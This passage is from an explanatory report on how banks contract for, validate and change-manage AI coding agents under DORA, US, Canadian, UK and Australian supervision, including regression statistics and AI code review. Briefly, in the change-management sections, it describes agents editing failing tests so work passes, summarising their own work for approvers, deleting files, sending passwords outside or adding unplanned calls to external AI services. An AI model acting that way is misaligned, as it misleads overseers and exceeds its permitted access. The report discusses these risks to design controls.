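| Performance | A clear description of the service and its service levels | Precise targets, and notice of developments that could materially affect the service |
| Location and subcontracting | Where the vendor works and stores data; whether it may subcontract critical services, and on what conditions | Further terms under the EU's subcontracting standards |
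| Data | Protection of the data, and its return if the vendor fails or the contract ends | No separate data term |
| Incidents and resilience | Help with incidents, free or at a price agreed in advance | Tested contingency plans and, where relevant, participation in the bank's security tests |
| Inspection | Full cooperation with the bank's supervisors | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit by the bank and its supervisors |
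| Ending the contract | Termination rights and minimum notice periods | A transition period |

DORA's subcontracting standards, in force since July 2025, apply when a subcontractor supports a critical or important function. The vendor must tell the bank about material changes to its subcontractors early enough for the bank to assess them and object. If the vendor goes ahead despite an objection, the bank may end the contract. Microsoft offers eligible financial customers a DORA addendum that includes a termination right of this kind.

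The 2023 US guidance covers many of the same topics, but lists them as matters for a bank to consider. If an American bank cannot get an audit right or certain information, the guidance advises it to record the gap, understand the risk and look for another way to reduce it. The bank may then sign the contract, whereas a European bank that accepts a contract without a compulsory term breaks the law.

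That difference gives vendors a strong interest in how European banks classify their products. CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews code changes, and its *DORA Addendum* follows the general list in Article 30 clause by clause. A bank that accepts the addendum also confirms that the tool does not support a critical or important function. If the bank later decides that it does, the audit rights and other additional terms apply only once CodeRabbit agrees in writing, possibly for an extra fee. But DORA makes the bank responsible for classification, so the bank could be legally required to have an audit right that its vendor is free to refuse. It should settle the classification before it signs.

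CodeRabbit says that an outage of its tool would not by itself stop a bank from serving its customers. That is probably true, but DORA's test also covers defective performance, and an AI reviewer that misses faults can contribute to defects in a bank's services.

CodeRabbit's contract also narrows some of the terms that DORA makes compulsory. DORA requires full cooperation with a bank's supervisors, but CodeRabbit agrees to cooperate only where it would not have to disclose proprietary information. An examiner who asked how the tool decides which faults to report might therefore get no answer. CodeRabbit helps with incidents free of charge only if it alone was at fault. Otherwise, it charges its usual professional rates for anything beyond the basic notifications.

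Terms can also depend on which plan a bank buys and from whom. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, offers a standard DORA addendum to any regulated customer but offers the extra terms for critical services only to customers on its Enterprise plan. GitHub's *Customer Terms* list special amendments for US government bodies and educational institutions but none for financial firms. Customers who buy GitHub products through Microsoft use their Microsoft agreement instead of those terms. A European bank might therefore get better terms for the same Copilot licence by buying it through Microsoft, but it should first confirm that Microsoft's DORA addendum covers GitHub products.

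### From the seller to the model company and the cloud

Each company in the invented bank's chain owes its contractual duties to its own customer. If the AI company's model causes the rounding error, the bank can complain to the software company, which can complain to the AI company. Under terms like Anthropic's, the AI company's liability would not exceed what the software company had paid it in the past year. If the same fault had harmed fifty of the software company's customers, the software company could recover no more than that amount for all fifty together.

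Some of a vendor's duties extend to its subcontractors. OpenAI's data addendum requires it to impose comparable data-protection duties on its subcontractors and makes it liable, within its usual limits, for their failures as if they were its own. Audit rights are harder to extend. DeepL's *DORA Addendum* explains that the AI translation company cannot let customers audit its subcontractors directly because those subcontractors are not parties to the customer's contract.

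The trade groups ask US supervisors to confirm that a bank's risk-management duties extend only to companies with which it has a contract. The bank would check that its vendor supervises subcontractors properly, but would not have to vet, monitor or audit those "Nth parties" itself. The groups add that a bank may face legal hurdles even in asking to see its vendor's contracts with suppliers. They also argue that examiners should not criticize a bank for lacking information it cannot obtain commercially.

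In October 2025, New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance saying that financial firms "may not delegate responsibility for compliance" with its cybersecurity regulation, as American Banker's *New York says banks are responsible for vendors' cyber risk* reported. The department also advised firms to look at how a vendor selects, monitors and contracts with its own suppliers. It cited its 2023 action against the lender OneMain, whose online payments vendor had given old account numbers to new customers without clearing them first, so some customers could see other people's private information. The guidance added no new duties, but the regulation behind it is binding, so a bank that the department regulates has more than federal guidance to consider.

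The trade groups accept that banks remain responsible for work they hand to others, and New York's advice about fourth parties mainly concerns how the vendor manages them, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. They differ over what an examiner may expect a bank to know. The European Commission faced the same question in January 2025, when it rejected a draft of the subcontracting standards because its rules on monitoring the whole chain went further than DORA allowed. The final version left those rules out.

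The trade groups' limit seems reasonable for most subcontractors. A bank with 1,000 vendors, each relying on 20 others, could not usefully investigate 20,000 companies. A coding agent is a harder case because the fourth party supplies the model that writes the code. The software company could supervise its suppliers carefully and still know little about how the AI company trained the model. A bank that checked only that supervision would learn almost nothing about the model's behaviour. The bank could instead sign a contract directly with the AI company, which would at least give the bank its own rights.

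A direct contract would not give the bank much bargaining power, though. The trade groups say that banks depend on so few AI and cloud companies that they cannot credibly threaten to leave. Banks told the groups that showing a reluctant vendor the relevant passage in the 2023 guidance helps, and some feared that a shorter text would weaken their negotiating position. The September 2026 draft leaves out the detailed lists that banks used this way.

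The groups' request for leniency could have a similar effect. If examiners excuse a bank whenever a vendor withholds information, the bank has less reason to press for the information and the vendor has less reason to provide it. The groups' proposal that banks report refusals to the agencies would help offset this, because the agencies could then look for vendors that refuse repeatedly.

### Whether supervisors can examine the AI company

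US supervisors have a power over vendors that banks lack. Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a bank outsources certain services, its federal supervisor can regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The OCC reminded vendors of this in its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks’ Engagement with Core Service Providers* (Federal Register, November 2025), which also names AI among the essential functions that third parties provide to community banks.

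It is unclear whether the Act covers a model company. The services it lists include calculating and posting interest, preparing statements, and other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar work. A firm that calculated the invented bank's savings interest would be covered. But the coding agent only changes the program that calculates the interest, and the bank runs that program itself. Supervisors could argue that writing banking software is similar enough to the listed services. The software company could reply that it only sells a tool to developers.

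The Act applies to services that a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise", so it may apply to the AI company even without a direct contract. Supervisors would still have to show that the company was performing a covered service for the bank. A direct contract would establish that the company was serving the bank, but not that the Act covers the service.

The trade groups do not recommend relying on the Act for now. They cite a shortage of examiners, doubt about which vendors it covers, and the difficulty of examining large technology companies under rules written for banks. It is also uncertain whether an agency could issue a matter requiring attention to a company that is not a bank. Even so, the groups see many of these obstacles as questions of priority. More than 4,000 banking organisations must manage third-party risk, while only a handful of cloud companies and about as few model companies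 serve much of the industry. The groups suggest that supervisors could make vendors more cooperative just by saying they are prepared to use the Act.

One examination of a model company could in principle save thousands of banks from asking it the same questions. Anthropic took part in the roundtable behind the trade groups' report, though the groups say participants did not necessarily endorse it. If the agencies conclude that the Act is too narrow, the groups want them to say so and take the matter to Congress.

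### What a certificate could establish

Shared certification would also reduce the repetition without giving supervisors new powers. The trade groups propose a "common app", a standard set of due diligence questions that a vendor would answer once for many banks. The FDIC is exploring a more ambitious option, a standards body that would probably be called the Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization (BISDO). Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a July 2026 draft in which BISDO would write standards that meet supervisors' expectations. Independent assessors would judge vendors against those standards, and BISDO would publish a register of the vendors and products that passed.

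Certification would be voluntary, and a bank could still use a vendor that was not on the register. The law firm Clark Hill expects small banks to benefit most. It also asks whether banks or supervisors would come to treat a certificate as compulsory in practice, who would pay for the scheme, and whether BISDO would have enough expertise to assess new technology. The FDIC is likely to provide the initial funding. Reports suggest that the OCC may join, but the Federal Reserve has not indicated its plans.

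A certificate would work well for facts that many banks need and that change slowly, such as the vendor's finances, its ownership and how it controls its employees' access. It would work less well for a coding agent's performance, which can change with each model update. If an assessor tests the software company's agent in January and the AI company updates its model every month, by December the bank would be using a version eleven updates newer than the one that passed. BISDO plans to monitor certified vendors continuously, but the assessors would have to repeat their technical tests every month to keep up.

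BISDO could deal with this by certifying a particular version. The certificate would name the model, the agent's settings, the tests and the results, and would lapse when any component changed. It would be accurate, but a vendor that updated its product monthly might spend much of the year without a valid certificate.

BISDO could also certify how the vendor manages updates. An assessor would check whether the vendor had announced its last twelve model changes in advance, run the same tests before each one, published any declines in performance and kept the previous version available. This certificate could remain valid through an update, and it would give banks assurance about updates that the published contracts mostly lack. A good record would not prove that the next model was safe, but the bank would be more likely to hear about the model in time to test it.

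Neither certificate would cover how a particular bank uses the agent. The same certified product could be suitable for the invented bank's marketing team and dangerous for its payments team, so the bank would still have to test it with its own code and settings.

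## Validating a model that the bank does not own

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC published guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on how banks should test models. It followed a financial crisis in which many banks' models had underestimated how badly different investments could lose value together. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017. In April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a version that leaves out generative AI, so a US bank that wants to validate a coding agent has to adapt the method itself.

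### The 2011 method

Under the 2011 guidance, validating a model, such as one that estimates how many of a bank's borrowers will default, had three elements. The software company ModelOp lists them in its *SR 11-7* as conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators ask whether the model's design suits its purpose and examine the evidence its developers gathered. If a model that predicts loan defaults was built only on data from years when house prices rose, it could badly underestimate defaults in a slump. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as intended in use. Validators confirm that the right data reaches it and compare its estimates with those of another model. In outcomes analysis, they compare the estimates with what happened. If the model predicted 300 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 450 defaulted, the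 bank would probably need to adjust it.

In its 2011 cover letter to the guidance, the Federal Reserve also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence, so it is weaker if their bonuses depend on launching the model or if the business can ignore them.

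Some of this method suits a coding agent better than a model that predicts loan defaults. The hypothetical bank can test the agent's code within minutes, but it may wait years to learn which borrowers default. Conceptual soundness is much harder to assess. The bank can't inspect the AI company's training data, and even the AI company can't reliably predict from the model's internal numbers how it will handle a rounding rule. The bank can monitor the agent, but the vendor may replace the model at any time.

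The 2011 text called it good practice to fully validate every model "at some fixed interval", which banks often took to mean every year. The OCC (2025) said that even small, simple banks had fully validated their models every year or set up modeling teams in case something went wrong with a vendor's model. Fully validating a coding agent every year would be expensive and would still miss most updates.

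### What changed in April 2026

The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve SR 26-2, OCC Bulletin 2026-13) defines a model more narrowly than the 2011 guidance did. It limits the term to complex quantitative methods that use theories from statistics, economics or finance to produce estimates from data. The 2011 definition did not require the method to be complex. The new guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

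At the invented bank, the program that predicts defaults is a model under this definition, but the program that calculates savings interest is not. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI, including coding agents, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The next sentence of the footnote says that a bank's general risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, including such tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative AI is therefore not exempt from supervisors' expectations. But the footnote doesn't specify what a bank should test, how often, or who should do it.

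For models that remain in scope, the agencies kept effective challenge and the three elements of validation. They relaxed their position on independence, and now write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. They also accept that comparing a model with others may sometimes be more practical than evaluating its theory, which helps anyone borrowing the method for a coding agent. Banks should still validate vendors' models, even when the vendor withholds the code, data or methodology.

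The new guidance also has limited force. The agencies consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and promise not to criticize a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The agencies planned to return to generative AI. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, they promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. A request for information asks the public for evidence and opinions and often comes before new guidance. In *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), FINOS, an industry body for open-source software in finance, treated the exclusion as an opportunity for banks to influence what came next. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA still described the request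 as "planned" in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). There was no sign of it by early December, more than seven months after the promise.

### The dispute over leaving generative AI out

Bowman defended the exclusion in the speech on AI published in May 2026, saying that supervisors had gradually stretched the 2011 guidance beyond its original purpose. Bowman expects other risk-management practices to support banks' adoption of generative and agentic AI, and thinks new technology may need a different approach.

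That account is fairly convincing for coding agents. The 2011 definition also required a quantitative estimate, so a bank had to stretch it to cover a tool that writes software. A validation team that followed the old guidance closely could have spent months asking the vendor for documents about the model's design without learning whether the agent wrote good code.

Critics accept much of this but object that the agencies did not replace the old method. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says it was sensible to remove a poorly fitting framework but risky not to replace it. It says examiners will probably keep asking banks how they test and challenge their AI. It also notes that the 2011 guidance gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, whereas several agents may work in a chain, each using the previous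 one's output. At the invented bank, one agent might write a change, another review it and a third release it. Each could do well in its own tests while the three together let through a fault that all of them tend to miss.

In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (American Banker), Chris Stanley defends the agencies' flexibility. Stanley considers full validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for a model that its vendor keeps updating and that staff can use for almost anything. Stanley also warns that not using a model carries risk. If a bank spends a year validating an AI tool that finds security flaws, those flaws stay open to attackers, who don't have to validate their own tools first.

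Stanley's argument shows why a bank shouldn't hold back every tool until validation is complete, but it doesn't show that testing is useless. A bank can test one version of a tool on one kind of work and repeat the test when the version changes. The agencies could have recommended this without writing a detailed framework for a technology that might soon change.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners to use when evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, and that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. It considers a simple agent that can start transactions potentially riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. That supports ranking a coding agent separately for each team that uses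 it.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC regards some principles of model risk management as useful for generative AI too. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the possible consequences, how quickly the model changes, and whether it gives different answers to the same request. The framework sets no expectations for banks, so it doesn't fill the gap that critics describe. But banks can now see which questions an OCC examiner might ask.

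Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools they could use. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's definition is much broader. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers banks, insurers and trust companies. The previous version applied to models that produced quantitative estimates, but the new one applies to any model that "processes input data to generate results", according to DWW's *New guidance for AI models financial sector take effect May 2027*. A coding agent takes in a task and existing code and produces new code, so it seems to fall under the guideline.

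During the consultation, some respondents asked for a narrower definition. OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad" and that institutions should manage each model according to its risk rating. A Canadian bank could therefore test an agent that edits payment code much more thoroughly than an assistant that suggests website text, which it could give a low rating and do little more than record.

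Respondents also asked for a grace period to validate a vendor's update after it went live. OSFI refused, although it allows institutions to have an exceptions policy for limited, specific uses of a model before validation is complete. A bank whose vendor updates a coding agent without warning would be using an unvalidated version from the moment of the update, and might not know it. To comply, the bank would probably need either a contract that lets it delay updates or an exceptions policy prepared in advance.

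The law firm Torys warns in *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) that many AI vendors may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting that the guideline calls for. Canadian banks could end up doing more of the testing themselves. Under the guideline, banks should document how they monitor a model, including the thresholds that trigger action and whom to tell when the model crosses one.

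The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took a position closer to Canada's in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Under the statement's definition, a model applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical methods, but its output can be qualitative. A coding agent could well meet this definition, because its language model uses statistical methods to produce text. Independent validation is one of the statement's five principles, and the PRA expects banks to satisfy themselves that vendors' models meet the banks' own standards.

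If the invented bank had branches in Toronto, London and New York, it might have to treat the same agent as a model in Toronto and London but not in New York. It would be simpler to test the agent once, to the Canadian standard, and use the results everywhere.

### Whether a coding agent needs validation at all

A bank's developers could reasonably ask why they should validate the agent when they already check its work. They can read a code change and run automated tests on it, whereas a loan officer can't tell that a default estimate is wrong by looking at it. If tests or reviews catch every faulty change, it hardly matters whether the agent gets one change in a hundred wrong or ten.

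This is a good argument for an assistant that suggests a few lines at a time, because the developer knows what the code should do and can discard a bad suggestion in seconds. The argument is weaker for the invented bank's 4,000 agent-written changes a day, because reviewers miss some faults. Suppose 2% of the changes contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 90% of those. Of the 80 faulty changes a day, eight get through. If an update doubles the fault rate to 4%, 16 get through, even though reviewers still catch 90%.

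A single reviewer would be unlikely to notice that the update had doubled the rate of serious faults. A developer who reviews one change a day would find a serious fault about once every ten working weeks before the update and once every five afterwards. The bank could see the difference only by collecting results across many changes, as outcomes analysis does for other models.

If the agent misunderstands the interest rule and writes both the code and its tests, the tests may pass even though the code is wrong. An AI reviewer based on the same model may make the same error. To catch such an error, the bank needs someone to write at least some tests from the interest rule itself, without looking at the agent's code.

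Some harm also happens before anyone reviews the code. An agent that deletes a folder or sends a password to an outside website may still submit a good code change. A bank that lets an agent run commands therefore has to test the agent's actions as well as what it produces.

Finally, the agent may edit a model that SR 26-2 covers, such as the default model, even though the guidance excludes the agent itself. If the agent changes how that model handles missing incomes, the code can run without errors and still produce worse estimates. The bank would have to check the model's estimates again, as it would if an employee had made the change.

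A bank can therefore skip most of the work on conceptual soundness and concentrate on outcomes analysis and monitoring. It should test and monitor agents most closely when they write many changes to critical systems. Nobody who chose the agent or has to meet a target for its use should run these tests.

### Telling whether an update made the agent worse

Suppose the invented bank keeps 200 test tasks from its own past work, such as correcting an interest calculation or adding a check to a payment. Each task has automated tests that the agent's answer must pass. The bank removes all later versions of the code from the test copy, because the agent might otherwise find the finished answer in the repository's history.

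In January, the agent passes 168 of the 200 tasks, or 84%. The vendor then updates the model without telling the bank, which the contract between them may well allow. In March, the agent passes 156, or 78%. The bank wants to know whether the new version is worse or the drop is due to chance.

One way is to treat the two results as separate samples, as if the bank had used 200 different tasks each time. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is:

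√(0.84 × 0.16 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 7.7 points. The agent's pass rate fell by six points, so the bank can't distinguish the fall from chance. The results are consistent with anything from a fall of 13.7 points to an improvement of 1.7.

Increasing the set to about 330 tasks would shrink the margin to six points, so a measured drop of that size would just stand out. But if the agent's true pass rate had fallen by six points, the measured drop would be smaller about half the time, and the bank would miss it. The bank would need about 670 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the decline. If each new task took a developer half a day to prepare, the extra 470 would take roughly a year of work.

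Fortunately, the bank used the same 200 tasks both times, so it can compare the results task by task. Suppose they look like this:

| | Passed in March | Failed in March |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed in January** | 152 | 16 |
| **Failed in January** | 4 | 28 |

The 180 tasks on which the agent got the same result provide little evidence about which version is better, since most were probably either easy for both or too hard for both. Of the 20 tasks whose result changed, 16 got worse and four got better. If the update had made no difference, each of the 20 would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Twenty coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 16 to 4 only about 1.2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse on this kind of work.

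The margin on the six-point fall also shrinks:

1.96 × √(20 − 12² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

Here, 20 is the number of tasks whose result changed and 12 is the difference between 16 and four. The likely fall is now between 1.7 and 10.3 points, and the bank did not have to write any new tasks to learn this.

Pairing helps less when more results change. If 30 tasks had got worse and 18 had got better, the pass rate would still have fallen from 84% to 78%, but the margin would have been about 6.7 points and the bank could not have ruled out chance. The calculation for separate samples is equivalent to assuming that about 62 results changed, the number expected if a task's January result did not help predict its March result.

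The bank can make this comparison only if it saves the result of each task. If it recorded only "84%" in January, it would have to use the wider margin, because it can't retest a version that the vendor has withdrawn.

The bank should also run each task several times, because a coding agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time without any update. This random variation makes a real decline harder to detect. Running every task five times on each version and comparing the average results cuts the variance from this source to a fifth. Repeated runs take more computing time but need no new tasks. They can't make up for a poor selection of tasks, though. If none of the 200 tasks involves currency conversion, repeating them won't reveal that the new version is bad at it.

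Regular testing produces false alarms. If the bank tests the agent weekly and treats any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance as a warning, it should expect two or three warnings a year even if the agent never changes. After a warning, the bank could repeat the test with a reserve set of tasks before deciding that the agent has got worse.

The bank should also check which tasks failed rather than rely on the total. If all 16 newly failed tasks involved interest calculations, the savings team would have reason to stop using the agent for them immediately, but if they involved web page layout, the bank might do nothing. The total can also hide a serious problem, because an update that fixes 20 easy tasks but breaks ten payment tasks raises the pass rate.

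When the bank finds a decline, it may not be able to return to the old version, but it can still limit how it uses the new one. SR 26-2 suggests limits on use or closer monitoring when a bank has to use a conventional model before validation is complete, and either would work here. For example, the payments team could go back to accepting suggestions one at a time while the marketing team carries on as before.

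## Getting AI-written code through change management

A bank can learn from testing how often its coding agent makes mistakes, but not which new changes contain them. Change management has to catch those changes before they reach customers. Banks designed the process for human authors, who write fairly slowly, usually know why they wrote each line and can answer a colleague's questions. An agent can produce a change in minutes, and the person who asked for it may not have read it closely.

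### One change, from ticket to rollback

In the EU, DORA's technical standards (on EUR-Lex) make most of these steps compulsory. Article 16 covers how a bank develops and tests software, and Article 17 covers how the bank changes it. Neither mentions AI, so a bank has to work out what they require when the savings team asks its agent to correct the rounding of interest.

The work starts with a ticket, a written request for the change. Article 17 requires the bank to document a change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome. A developer who has spent years on the savings team can often work from a vague ticket, because they know the missing details or ask for them. For example, "Correct the rounding" doesn't specify whether to round interest every day or once a month. On $1,000 at 2% a year, a saver earns about 5.48 cents a day. Rounding each day's interest to 5 cents gives $1.50 after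 30 days, while rounding once at the end gives $1.64. An agent may pick one method without asking, so the ticket has to state the rule. Reviewers and testers can then check the code against it.

At the coding step, the bank assumes that the author understands the program. That is less certain with an agent, which lets people change code they barely know. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects came from contributors who did not own any of the code. Projects merged about 80% of those contributors' AI-assisted changes without an explicit review, although such contributors got the most feedback when they wrote the code themselves. An agent may also break rules that an experienced developer knows. Article 16 generally bars real customer data from test systems unless the bank first anonymises, pseudonymises or randomises it. An agent would breach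 that rule if it copied a saver's account into a test to reproduce the rounding error.

Next, a colleague reviews the code. Reviewers normally adjust to the author, perhaps reading a new recruit's work more slowly, and they can ask why a line is there. With an agent, they have only the session log and the developer's recollection of the request. A label saying that AI wrote the code may also change what they look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, reviewers who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors but more quality or consistency problems in code labelled as AI-written, while less trusting reviewers expected more logical errors. A reviewer who trusts AI might therefore pay too little attention to the arithmetic in the rounding change.

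Automated tests follow review, though many banks also run them before it. Article 16 requires source code reviews with both static testing, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. The bank must match the amount of testing to the importance of the business process. Tests work best when their author understands the rule being tested and has no reason to make them easy. An agent that has to make the tests pass may edit a failing test instead of fixing the code. The bank can prevent this by keeping the tests for critical systems where the agent cannot change them, or by requiring separate approval for any change to an existing test.

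The person who approves the release often reads a summary instead of the code. If the agent wrote the summary too, the approver depends on the agent's account of its own work. It would be safer for the pipeline to fill in the approval record with the files changed, the test results and the reviewer's name.

Release and rollback depend on whether staff can find the change that caused a problem. This gets harder as each release contains more changes, and the on-call engineer may be looking at code that nobody on the team wrote. Article 17 requires procedures for aborting a change or recovering from one that fails. Restoring the old program takes minutes but does not correct interest the bank has already paid, so the rollback plan also needs a way to repair the accounts.

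Banks can shorten these steps in an emergency, but Article 17 requires them to assess and approve the change afterwards. An agent makes this shortcut more tempting because it can offer a plausible fix within minutes of an outage. A rise in the share of changes labelled as emergencies would suggest that teams were using the shortcut to avoid the queue.

### BaFin on code that a machine wrote

Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has considered how these standards apply to coding assistants. Its basic position is that the same rules apply to all code, whether a person or a machine writes it. This position appears in its non-binding guidance on AI, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (18 December 2025), which draws partly on conversations with financial firms.

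BaFin warns that machine-written code may call AI functions the user does not know about. Suppose a developer asks an agent to sort complaints by subject, and the agent adds a line that sends each complaint to an outside AI service. The bank now has an unplanned AI system, with a new supplier and a new flow of customer data. BaFin suggests static analysis to find such calls. It adds that banks can gain further assurance by checking the code's quality and whether people can understand it, and recommends adequate documentation for later testers.

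The guidance also covers staff outside the IT department, who can now build complex applications with an AI assistant. DORA's standards apply to their software too, though the bank may take a risk-based approach. If a treasury analyst has an agent write a program that forecasts how much cash the bank needs each morning, the bank has to test that program in proportion to the harm it could do, which requires knowing that the program exists.

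Treating human-written and AI-written code alike makes sense for any single change, because a faulty line costs savers the same amount whoever wrote it. However, this does not help a bank decide who may approve an agent's code or how to handle a much larger volume of it.

### Who counts as the author

Segregation of duties guards against fraud as well as mistakes. A developer who wants to divert fractions of a cent into a private account has to get the change past a colleague who would gain nothing from the theft and could lose their job for approving it.

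When an agent writes the code, a bank could treat the agent as the author and let the developer who asked for the change approve it. Or it could treat the developer as the author and the agent as a tool, in which case someone else has to approve the change. The choice also affects how review statistics are interpreted. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.1% of agents' pull requests on GitHub were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if those developers count as independent reviewers, but less if they count as authors.

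DORA's standards largely avoid the problem because Article 17 requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request or implement it. The developer requested the rounding change and so cannot approve it, whether or not the agent counts as its author. This is also the better rule in practice, because someone who wrote a misleading ticket will probably misread the result in the same way, and someone who asked for a fraudulent change will not report it. The article refers to functions rather than individuals, though, so a bank may also have to show that a colleague on the same team is independent enough.

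A developer could still get around the rule by asking one agent to write the change and another to approve it. The log would show two accounts, but one person would have controlled both. Article 21 requires segregation of duties to prevent access rights from being combined in this way. The bank would need to record who instructs each agent and program its pipeline to reject approvals from the person who instructed the agent that wrote the change, or from any other agent that person controls. These checks would not work if agents used their developers' own logins, which is one reason Canada's supervisor recommends separate accounts.

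### Whether a second AI is an independent reviewer

AI tools already review a lot of code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61% and only AI reviewers for most of the rest. People took part in reviewing 16% of the total.

That figure reflects open-source projects more than attitudes to AI. In projects where the researchers could compare the two kinds of pull request, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues also found that projects merged more than half of agents' accepted changes without any human review in mid-2025, but only about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for people's changes. Banks usually require an approval, so these figures shouldn't be applied to them directly.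 But a bank's records could mislead it if they count a change as reviewed when only an AI tool has commented on it.

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of faults will together miss 16% if their misses are independent, but still 40% if they miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are likely to miss the same faults because they have similar designs and training data. It also argues that without an outside specification, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself.

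In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested how much a different model adds to the review of AI-generated work. The sample was 30 pieces of work containing 150 planted errors. Ten pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%, still missing over four in ten. This mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. Newer models may find more errors.

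Song's results offer less support for giving the reviewer the requirements. The two weaker outside models scored slightly higher without them, and the strongest scored about the same. Song did not test whether these differences were due to chance. The requirements were just the original request, which may be much less useful to a reviewer than a precise rule for rounding interest.

AI reviewers also take up human time. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, 2026) analysed 7,416 AI comments and found that pull requests with more AI comments took longer to resolve, and that the comments on them were less relevant on average. Difficult changes may attract more comments and take longer anyway, so the comments did not necessarily cause the delay.

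A bank can get most of the benefit of AI review by treating the AI reviewer as another automated test that can hold up a change but not approve it. The problems it misses then do little harm, unless human reviewers are less careful because the AI has already checked the change. DORA's change standards do not require the approver to be a person, so a bank might argue that a separate control team could let its own AI approve changes to website text, but this would be much harder to defend for changes to the code that calculates savings interest.

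### What happens to reviewers' time

Suppose the invented bank's 4,000 developers submit 12,000 changes a week and colleagues spend 30 minutes reviewing each one, for a total of 6,000 hours a week. Suppose the agent then raises the number of changes to 18,000 a week. This is a cautious assumption, because one agent task per developer per working day would add 20,000 changes a week. If the bank allows no more time for review, each change gets 20 minutes.

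Suppose also that 5% of changes contain a fault, and that reviewers catch 60% of these faults in a 30-minute review but 50% in a 20-minute one. All these inputs are illustrative, and a bank would have to measure its own.

| Illustrative week | Before the agent | With the agent, same total hours | With the agent, same time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 12,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Minutes per review | 30 | 20 | 30 |
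| Hours of review | 6,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Faulty changes | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Share caught | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Faults that escape review | 240 | 450 | 360 |

Changes rise by half, but escaped faults nearly double. Of the 210 additional escapes, 120 come from the larger volume and 90 from the shorter reviews. To bring escaped faults back to 240, reviewers would have to catch 73% of faults, well above their original rate.

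Better AI-written code would not fully solve this problem. Even if the agent's 6,000 changes were flawless, the other 12,000 would still contain 600 faults. With 20 minutes for each review, reviewers would miss 300 of them, compared with 240 before the bank bought the agent.

The bank could take the extra 3,000 hours from the time the agent saves. That is 45 minutes a week for each of 4,000 developers, which seems manageable if the agent is as useful as its buyers hope. But a bank that has already counted all the saved time as extra output, or cut staff to match, won't have those 45 minutes. The longer reviews would still leave 360 escaped faults, so the bank would need other remedies as well.

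### What APRA found in Australia

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has seen signs of this pressure. In late 2025, it examined how a selected group of large banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees were using AI. It described the common weaknesses in a letter to all the firms it regulates on 30 April 2026 (APRA, 2026). APRA does not name the firms or say how many it examined.

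All the firms were adopting AI, and many were trying or introducing it in software engineering. APRA found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted development were "placing strain on the effectiveness of change and release management controls". The letter is good evidence that large financial firms have this problem, but it does not show how large the problem is, because it gives no figures on review times or failed releases. It also does not identify which controls were under most strain.

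The rest of the letter covers most of a bank's AI controls:

| Area | What APRA found | What APRA expects |
|---|---|---|
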